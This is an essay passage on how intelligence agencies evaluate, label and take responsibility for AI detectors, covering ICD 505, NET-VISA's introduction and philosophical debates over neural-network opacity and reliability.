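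The study found general agreement that final assessments would usually need to say only that AI had been used, and that some minor uses needed no label. The all-source analyst remains responsible for weighing the model's error rates before she writes, which she can do only if somebody gives them to her. This approach to labelling is looser than ICD 505's, but the two rules are meant for different readers, since the American notice accompanies the data and the British advice covers what reaches a minister.

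In 2024 Britain's intelligence agencies had detailed internal policies on AI, but there were no formally agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems used in government. Hughes and colleagues recommended a two-level scheme, which agencies did not have to follow. A central programme would check that a model met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that it came with a record of its known biases. Because a model that is sound in general can still be wrong for a particular coast or language, each organisation would then test it on its own specific problem, using an accredited process.

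Hughes and colleagues also give the case for using such systems despite their faults. British assessments are supposed to be comprehensive, but analysts already leave material unread for lack of time. If software can find connections in that material that people would miss, refusing to use it risks leaving assessments less complete. Every detector makes some errors, so an official who considers only those errors, and not what analysts miss without the detector, will never approve one.

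### How intelligence workers gain and lose trust

People who work with AI daily judge it partly by things other than its test results. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked people in intelligence to describe specific times they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The most common factors were how well the system performed and whether people could understand its output. Most incidents involved at least two factors.

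Trust also depended on who had developed a system, who else used its results, and whether users had been involved in its development. An analyst might treat a trusted laboratory's report in a similar way, and this can be reasonable because a developer's frank answers are useful evidence about a system. However, the interviews recorded when trust rose or fell without establishing whether those changes were justified. An analyst could come to trust a poor detector because its builders were helpful and its early cases were easy.

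### Introducing NET-VISA beside an older program

The organisation that monitors the nuclear test-ban treaty offers a rare public example of how to introduce a learned system. Its stations around the world pick up vibrations, and software groups detections from different stations that appear to come from the same event. For many years a program called Global Association has done this by searching a grid of possible locations for detections whose arrival times fit an event at each one. Analysts then review the automatic list, correct or discard its events, and add any it missed.

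NET-VISA, which researchers began developing in 2009, treats the task as a problem in probability. It is not a neural network. Its designers wrote a model of how often events occur in each region, how long waves take to travel, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, and how often stations report noise. They fitted the numbers in that model to past data that analysts had reviewed. The program then searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded. For a single possible event, the reasoning is roughly

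odds of an event = prior odds × (product of the stations' likelihood ratios)

Each station's ratio compares how probable its record would be with the event and without it. In an invented example, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, and three stations each report a detection at the right moment. If such a detection has an 80 percent chance with an event and a 2 percent chance without one, each station multiplies the odds by 40. Together they raise the odds to 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent. A fourth station nearby would have detected the event 90 percent of the time but reported nothing. Its ratio is 0.10/0.98, so a specialist can see that the missing detection lowers the probability to about 40 percent.

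*NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) compares the program of the same name with the software then in operation. NET-VISA missed about 60 percent fewer of the events on the analysts' reviewed list than that software did. It also found events that the analysts had missed.

That second result makes false events harder to count, because an event in NET-VISA's output that is missing from the analysts' list may be a real earthquake they overlooked. The analysts had also started from the older program's list, which probably made them more likely to notice the events on it. A fair count of false alarms needs another reference, such as the records of a dense local network that can detect much smaller earthquakes.

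*NET-VISA from Cradle to Adulthood* (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisation moved NET-VISA from offline trials to operational use. From 2018, analysts could consult its results as a supplement to those of the older program, but an analyst still had to examine a proposed event before it entered the reviewed list. This limited the damage a false event could do and let the organisation keep learning how the new program behaved, though it gave the analysts some extra work.

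An intelligence agency could copy the arrangement by running both systems on the same data, having specialists examine the cases where they differ, and checking a sample against an outside source. It would have more trouble finding as many test cases. The monitors can use tens of thousands of earthquakes a year, while the only nuclear tests any country has announced this century are North Korea's six. So even here the evidence is mostly about finding and locating earthquakes, and a team looking for one type of launcher might have no substitute that is as plentiful.

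### Gaps beside the older safeguards

ICD 505 requires more than the older arrangements did. The rules for MASINT named responsible officials but did not require them to measure error rates. Agencies must now test AI repeatedly and keep an inventory of models. ODNI also requires that staff be able to challenge or reject an AI finding when appropriate, and that users be told how to report poor performance. There is no public information on how well agencies do this.

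The process is weakest at getting test results from the people who hold them to the analyst who needs them. A watermark shows her that AI was involved, and the registry may describe the model, but ODNI does not require the report to name the registry entry or the version in use. Without those details, she cannot match the report to the right entry. The collecting agency could fix this by putting the model's entry number and its false-alarm rate on comparable cases in the source description, which ICD 206 would already require her to pass on. Agencies may also waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver to ODNI's chief AI officer within three days, but the directive does not require them to tell the reader.

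The requirement to give notice of changes has a similar limit. Agencies must give 30 days' warning of an expected change to an AI system that could significantly harm another agency's work, and must report unexpected changes as soon as practicable. The warning goes to ODNI's chief AI officer, who passes it to the other agencies' AI officers as appropriate. It need not reach the analysts, who in 2002 were not told about the extra photography of Iraq. An update that raises average accuracy might not require a warning, even if it makes the network much worse at recognising ten particular vehicles, as one of Shaya's updates did.

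The agencies have improved their rules for withdrawing bad reports since the Iraq war. The WMD Commission had found no uniform rule for revising or recalling intelligence products, but ODNI now lists a 2020 policy memorandum on standards and procedures for both. To recall reports that relied on a faulty detector, agencies would still need a record of which version contributed to which report. Under ICD 505, they should keep data traceable between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", but they are not required to preserve old versions of a detector for rerunning disputed cases.

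AI can also increase secrecy. If a model might reveal classified data it has processed, its output is normally given the highest classification and tightest restrictions that apply to any of that data. A harmless-looking label on a picture could then be too sensitive to share with the analyst who needs it, or could reach her with the supporting detail removed.

Agencies do most of the checking themselves. An agency's own staff audit its AI and verify the audits, while ODNI's privacy office reports on AI oversight to the director at least once a year. Errors in NSA's phone-records programme persisted through that kind of internal review until lawyers from another department asked about them. Interim Intelligence Community guidance on large general-purpose models deals largely with rules on data about Americans. Outsiders also pay attention to those rules, but no comparable outsider is responsible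 for checking whether the launcher detector finds launchers.

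## Whether learned detectors differ in kind or in degree

ODNI has written separate rules for AI, and the British officials in Hughes and colleagues' exercise demanded more of a classifier than they normally would of other intelligence. Treating AI differently makes sense only if learned detectors differ from older processing in a way that affects whether analysts should rely on them. If they differ in degree, the same kinds of evidence can justify relying on both, but engineers have more trouble collecting enough of it for a learned detector. If they differ in kind, some of the grounds for relying on older instruments cannot apply to a learned detector. Philosophers of science have defended both positions, but they write mostly about laboratories and hospitals, and not all of their arguments apply equally well to radars and intercepted phone calls.

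### Physical causes and known principles

The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) argues for a difference in kind in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but claims that this justification differs from their justification for relying on instruments or human experts.

Duede divides instruments by what produces their output. Some produce it through a physical process. A Geiger counter, for example, holds an inert gas in an electric field. Radiation passing through the gas frees an electron, which frees more electrons, and the device measures the resulting charge. If the voltage is high enough, this happens whether or not the user understands it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could adequately explain how a lens bends light. People can reasonably rely on such an instrument,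 even an opaque one, once they have established the limits within which it behaves consistently.

Other instruments follow a procedure that somebody designed. Duede's main example is a computer simulation, which solves equations by approximation. Nobody can check every step, but users can know which mathematical principles the program applies, when those principles hold, and whether the programmers implemented them correctly.

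Duede argues that a neural network fits neither description. It runs on a physical computer, but someone doing the same sums on paper would get the same answer. It also follows a procedure, and engineers know every multiplication in it, but they don't know which principle the multiplications apply or when that principle holds. For example, nobody can say with confidence how a network recognises launchers.

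A radar whose images are labelled by a neural network combines a physical process with a calculation. The launcher's shape and materials affect the echo, which determines the brightness of each pixel, much as radiation produces a charge in the Geiger counter. The network then calculates a label from the pixels, and no law of physics guarantees that pixels labelled "launcher" came from a launcher. Duede recognises that many instruments combine physical and theoretical processes, and holds that each part needs its own justification. When an analyst reads that "radar detected a launcher", there may therefore be excellent grounds for trusting the echo but little more than a test score to support the label.

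But older systems also calculated the label rather than measuring it. A program compared an intercepted pulse with a library of signatures, and the name on each entry came from a person who may have been looking at the wrong radar. Those systems did follow a stated principle. Somebody chose to compare frequency, pulse interval and pulse width, and could explain why those features should distinguish one radar from another. If an agency replaces the library with a neural network, the sensor still responds to the physical signal, but the agency no longer has a stated principle for identifying the radar.

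### Older systems also learned from examples

Even systems with a stated principle contain numbers that were not derived from theory. Specialists calculate the averages and spreads in a radar's library entry from intercepts of that radar. Seismologists fitted the two constants in their yield formula to data from explosions in Nevada. Speech recognisers have depended on collections of examples for decades. If fitting a rule to data made a system different in kind, some traditional signals intelligence systems would differ in kind from others.

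However, examples determine much less of the yield formula than of a neural network. Seismologists chose its form, a straight line, and each constant has a meaning. The 0.81 in the Nevada formula is how much the magnitude rises when the yield increases tenfold, so a specialist can judge whether it is plausible. A network with ten million weights (an invented but ordinary size) would have about 2,700 weights for each of the 3,671 images in Shaya's MSTAR training set. Many different combinations of weights could fit those images equally well, and a specialist could not judge whether any single weight was plausible.

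Philosophers have had a similar argument about computer simulation. Several, including Humphreys, held that it required new thinking about scientific knowledge. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, replied that it raised few if any new philosophical problems. Some writers had been struck that simulations create "parallel worlds" for scientists to study in place of the real one, but Frigg and Reiss pointed out that scientists routinely study stand-ins. Scientists give a drug to a small group of patients to learn about everyone else, and put a model wing in a wind tunnel to learn about an aeroplane. In each case they must justify applying the result to what the stand-in represents.

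This reply also applies to learned detectors. Vehicles on a test range stand in for vehicles in a war, just as explosions in Nevada stood in for explosions in Kazakhstan. In both cases the stand-in differed in ways that mattered from what it represented, and good results on the stand-in did not reveal those differences.

Another of Frigg and Reiss's arguments gives less support to the view that neural networks are nothing new. They discuss a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in it. With the hinge locked, a student can solve the equation on paper. With the hinge free, only a computer can work out the motion, but the symbols still stand for an angle, a position and a momentum. Nobody has found a comparable meaning for most of the weights in a neural network. A reader could therefore accept everything Frigg and Reiss say about simulation and still think that neural networks are different in kind.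 Duede takes a similar position, arguing that people can examine and justify a simulation's procedures but not a network's.

### Judging a method by its record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism, a theory that a belief based on an algorithm's output is justified if the process behind it produces accurate outputs most of the time. Durán rejects the idea that users need to know the algorithm's principles. Under the theory, the same standard applies to a simulation, a library search and a neural network.

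Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, wants more than a test score before calling an algorithm reliable. He also wants evidence about its technical performance, how well its designers built relevant scientific knowledge into it, and how it fared when other researchers debated it and tried to replicate its results. His example is a network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 percent accuracy. Almost all the evidence for it was that facial features in the training photographs matched those in the test photographs. The network reflected no theory of what leads people to commit crimes, so Durán considers the accuracy figure the wrong reason to call it reliable. The same criticism can be made of the 99 percent scores on MSTAR.

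Duede also thinks test scores are insufficient. Networks with equal scores can behave differently in use, as Shaya's experiments suggested. He adds that in many real situations, unusual events are common as a group even though each one is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of the images a detector will meet in the field show something odd, such as a vehicle on its side or under a snow-covered net, and that there are 1,000 equally common kinds of oddity. A test set of 2,000 images would include about 100 odd ones, covering roughly 95 of the 1,000 kinds. About one field image in 22 would then show a kind of oddity missing from the test set.

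Medicine provides the best argument for putting results ahead of explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons harmed patients by performing radical mastectomies on the convincing theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. About half of the drugs that reach the last major stage of trials fail. Where people understand causes poorly, a careful trial is a better guide than a plausible explanation. A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because nobody can explain it may miss treatable disease.

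The comparison with medicine has limits. Aspirin works through a physical process in the body, so in Duede's terms it is more like a Geiger counter than a neural network. Doctors can usually find out what happened to their patients, but an agency may never learn whether the vehicle it flagged was a launcher. A launcher's owners also try to hide it, whereas patients rarely try to defeat a diagnosis.

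Medicine also shows how an accurate system can mislead people who use its predictions for the wrong purpose. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was correct for patients who received normal care, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, but it would have badly misled anyone deciding who needed intensive care. A detector trained on intelligence files could mislead analysts in the same way if, for instance, it learned which sites agencies had watched closely and analysts took its scores as a measure of activity.

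A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against letting black-box algorithms act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. That distinction applies well to intelligence work, where a person usually reads the output before anyone acts on it. Her review helps only if she can check the detector's label some other way.

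### Rare mistakes with serious consequences

Judging reliability by counting accurate outputs gives every mistake the same weight. Humphreys raised this objection to theories like Durán's, pointing to "statistically insignificant but serious errors". In his view, one bad enough mistake can be a reason to stop considering an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the algorithm's average accuracy.

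Suppose one aircraft detector makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, all of them confusing one type of airliner with another. A second detector makes two, but in one of them it labels an airliner as a bomber. Few air defence commanders would prefer the second detector, despite its lower error rate. Testing may not expose such a mistake in time, because testers need a great many cases to see a rare error even once, just as they do to measure a very low false-alarm rate.

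Durán takes the objection seriously but thinks the right response depends on what caused the mistake. A random fault should not recur when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, and users can keep relying on the algorithm. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing surgical masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should stop relying on it until the old conditions return or engineers adapt the method. If the evidence for reliability was the wrong sort, as with the criminal faces, users must adopt better evidence once it becomes available.

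The hardest case is one where nobody thought of the necessary check. Durán's example is NarxCare, a program that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. He thinks doctors should have compared the result with her medical history. The NSA's courier detector seems to have made a similar mistake with the Al Jazeera journalist.

Software with explicit rules can also make serious errors of this kind. Durán describes the first Ariane 5 rocket, which began to break up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, but the number was too large because the new rocket flew differently. The software had worked on the older rocket, and every instruction in it could be inspected. The explicit rules did not prevent the disaster, but they let investigators identify the calculation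 that had failed.

Durán's remedies are harder to apply to a neural network. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so rerunning it doesn't show whether a mistake is isolated or common. A specialist would have to try many similar images to find out how far the problem extends. When nobody has thought of the necessary check, Durán relies on people to judge the output by other means, which he calls a partial return to a human-centred approach. A doctor can look up a patient's history, but an analyst with a single radar image may have nothing comparable.

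### People who can answer for a result

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Inkeri Koskinen (2023) starts from the fact that scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check. She follows a common philosophical distinction between trusting a person, who can betray us, and relying on an object such as a rope, which can only disappoint us. She therefore holds that science needs trust in people who can take responsibility for what they do.

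She reconstructs the accepted view of instruments from this literature. On this view, scientists may use an instrument that is opaque to them as long as somebody understands how it works, takes responsibility for it and deserves to be trusted. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers in this way. An all-source analyst does much the same when calling a technical specialist about a yield estimate.

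Koskinen argues that nobody, including the developers, has the necessary understanding of a neural network. She cites a small, brightly coloured patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made image classifiers label a picture as a toaster whatever else was in it. It is not entirely clear why the patch works. Even honest, diligent developers may be unable to explain how their network will treat the next image. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how such tools fit into a system built on trust. She does not conclude that scientists should give them up.

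Her argument also covers the value judgments built into an instrument, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid a miss. An engineer sets a conventional radar's false-alarm rate and can defend the choice. Somebody also chooses the threshold for a neural network's score and is responsible for that decision. But training determines which kinds of vehicle the network gets wrong. One of Shaya's updates improved accuracy for 30 vehicles and reduced it for ten others, though nobody had decided that those ten mattered less.

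One objection is that older systems did not always meet Koskinen's condition. In 2009, NSA discovered that no one had a complete technical understanding of its phone-records programme. Schmidt and Blatt describe a similar difficulty with their rescue robot. Its AI components can easily involve hundreds of developers, and there is little information about the quality of their work. The accepted view describes how responsibility for instruments is supposed to work, but practice often falls short of it.

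A neural network still differs from these cases. NSA's staff could reconstruct their system by combining what each specialist knew, but a neural network's developers could pool everything they know and still be unable to say why it gave a particular label. Koskinen calls this opacity essential, in Humphreys's sense. Her argument doesn't need a claim that strong, because an analyst with a report due tomorrow has the same problem whether an explanation is impossible or just unavailable.

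Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people are hardly more transparent than algorithms. Someone deciding on a loan may be swayed by an applicant's neat clothes without realising it, and people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think it should give the sort of reasons we accept from people rather than describe the machine's internal workings. They also acknowledge that traditional expert systems, which follow rules written by people, could produce results that were hard to unravel.

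Intelligence history supports them up to a point. In 1964, NSA's linguists decided what a translated intercept referred to by a method Hanyok called a coin toss, and their readers did not know. An agency that accepted that translation but demanded a full explanation for software's output would be applying a double standard.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, answers that human and AI opacity carry different risks even if they are equally deep. Human minds evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so people have long experience of how other people go wrong. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. Hill is mainly concerned with extreme dangers to humanity and new forms of discrimination, but the argument also applies to more modest mistakes. A supervisor has a fair idea of which phrases a tired linguist might misread, but much less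 idea of what a retrained network might now confuse with a launcher. Familiar mistakes can still be serious, as when the Iraq analysts mistook an increase in photographs of trucks for an increase in activity.

Koskinen instead replies that scientists judge a claim by its public justification, which others can examine and which need not resemble how a colleague arrived at the idea. In intelligence work, a second linguist can listen to the recording without knowing how the first one thinks. If a network's output is itself the evidence, there may be no separate justification to examine.

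Her reply implies that opacity does little harm when a network only suggests where to look. Koskinen accepts this, citing another paper by Duede. If a network marks 50 places on a satellite image and an imagery analyst can identify what is at each one, the identifications don't depend on the network. Anything the network missed still matters, because nobody looked at the places it did not mark.

### Comparing four technical outputs

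Much of this dispute is about how philosophers should classify the reasons for relying on something. An analyst needs to know whether anyone understands when an output is valid, whether someone can trace an error to its cause, and whether a competent person is responsible for the result. The table applies these questions to four outputs, assuming the agency has kept the relevant data.

| Output | Does anyone know when it is valid? | Can someone trace an error? | Does a competent person answer for it? |
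|---|---|---|---|
| Selector match | Yes for the match; less so for who is using the phone | Yes, by checking the digits, the fields searched and the tasking record | Yes for the collection; less clearly for the speaker's identity |
| Yield estimate | Largely, though each test site needs its own calibration | Often, by comparing different waves and methods | Yes, though specialists may disagree |
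| Emitter match | Partly; unrecorded radars and modes cause trouble | Usually, though finding a wrong label takes outside evidence | Yes, the specialists who maintain the library |
| Neural classifier | Mainly for conditions like those in its tests | Partly, by experiment | Yes for the tests and approved uses; not for the reasoning behind a label |

The older processing methods have all produced errors. A neural classifier that has passed a demanding test on the coast where it will be used, with the same radar and a similar mix of ships, may deserve more confidence than American estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields did in the early 1980s.

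The classifier's errors are harder to predict in new conditions than errors in seismic yield estimates. Because seismologists knew that hot rock weakens P waves, they could correct most of the error in their estimates of Soviet yields before anyone had measured a Soviet explosion on site. Shaya had no similar principle for calculating how far the classifier's accuracy would fall in new scenery, and could find out only by testing it there.

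Errors can be hard to trace in any complicated system. Frigg and Reiss concede that when a simulation disagrees with observation, scientists may be unable to tell whether the fault is in the assumptions or the calculation. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, and Frigg and Reiss accept that simulation makes it worse. Two faults can even cancel each other out, so that the simulation works on known cases and fails on new ones. An agency with a mislabelled radar image faces a similar problem, because the fault could lie in the sensor, the image processing, the training labels or the network.

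Experiments can narrow down the cause of a learned detector's error. If they show that the detector labels a truck a "launcher" whenever it stands on gravel, specialists have found a cause they can describe to an analyst. But retraining the network to fix the error, unlike correcting a library entry, can also change its answers about unrelated vehicles.

An official can answer for a neural classifier much as a drug company answers for a medicine whose mechanism it does not understand. She can describe the tests, state the error rates and forbid uses outside the tested conditions. Schmidt and Blatt argue that how reliable a process must be depends on the moral stakes, so she would also have to decide which uses the error rates are good enough for. But she cannot defend a single disputed label by explaining how the network reached it, whereas the specialist responsible for an emitter match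 can explain the result, for instance by pointing out that the frequency fits well and the pulse width does not.

Neural classifiers differ from older methods mainly in degree when it comes to knowing when an output is valid and having somebody answer for it. But Duede is right that they lack something more basic, a principle that specialists can use to reason about untested cases and to repair only the part that failed. For practical purposes, that is a difference in kind, at least until researchers can explain these networks much better.

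Specialists can inspect some learned systems, however. NET-VISA's numbers come from past data, but each number stands for something a seismologist can check. ODNI's definition of AI would cover both NET-VISA and a neural network that labels launchers, although a specialist could explain why NET-VISA proposed a particular event.
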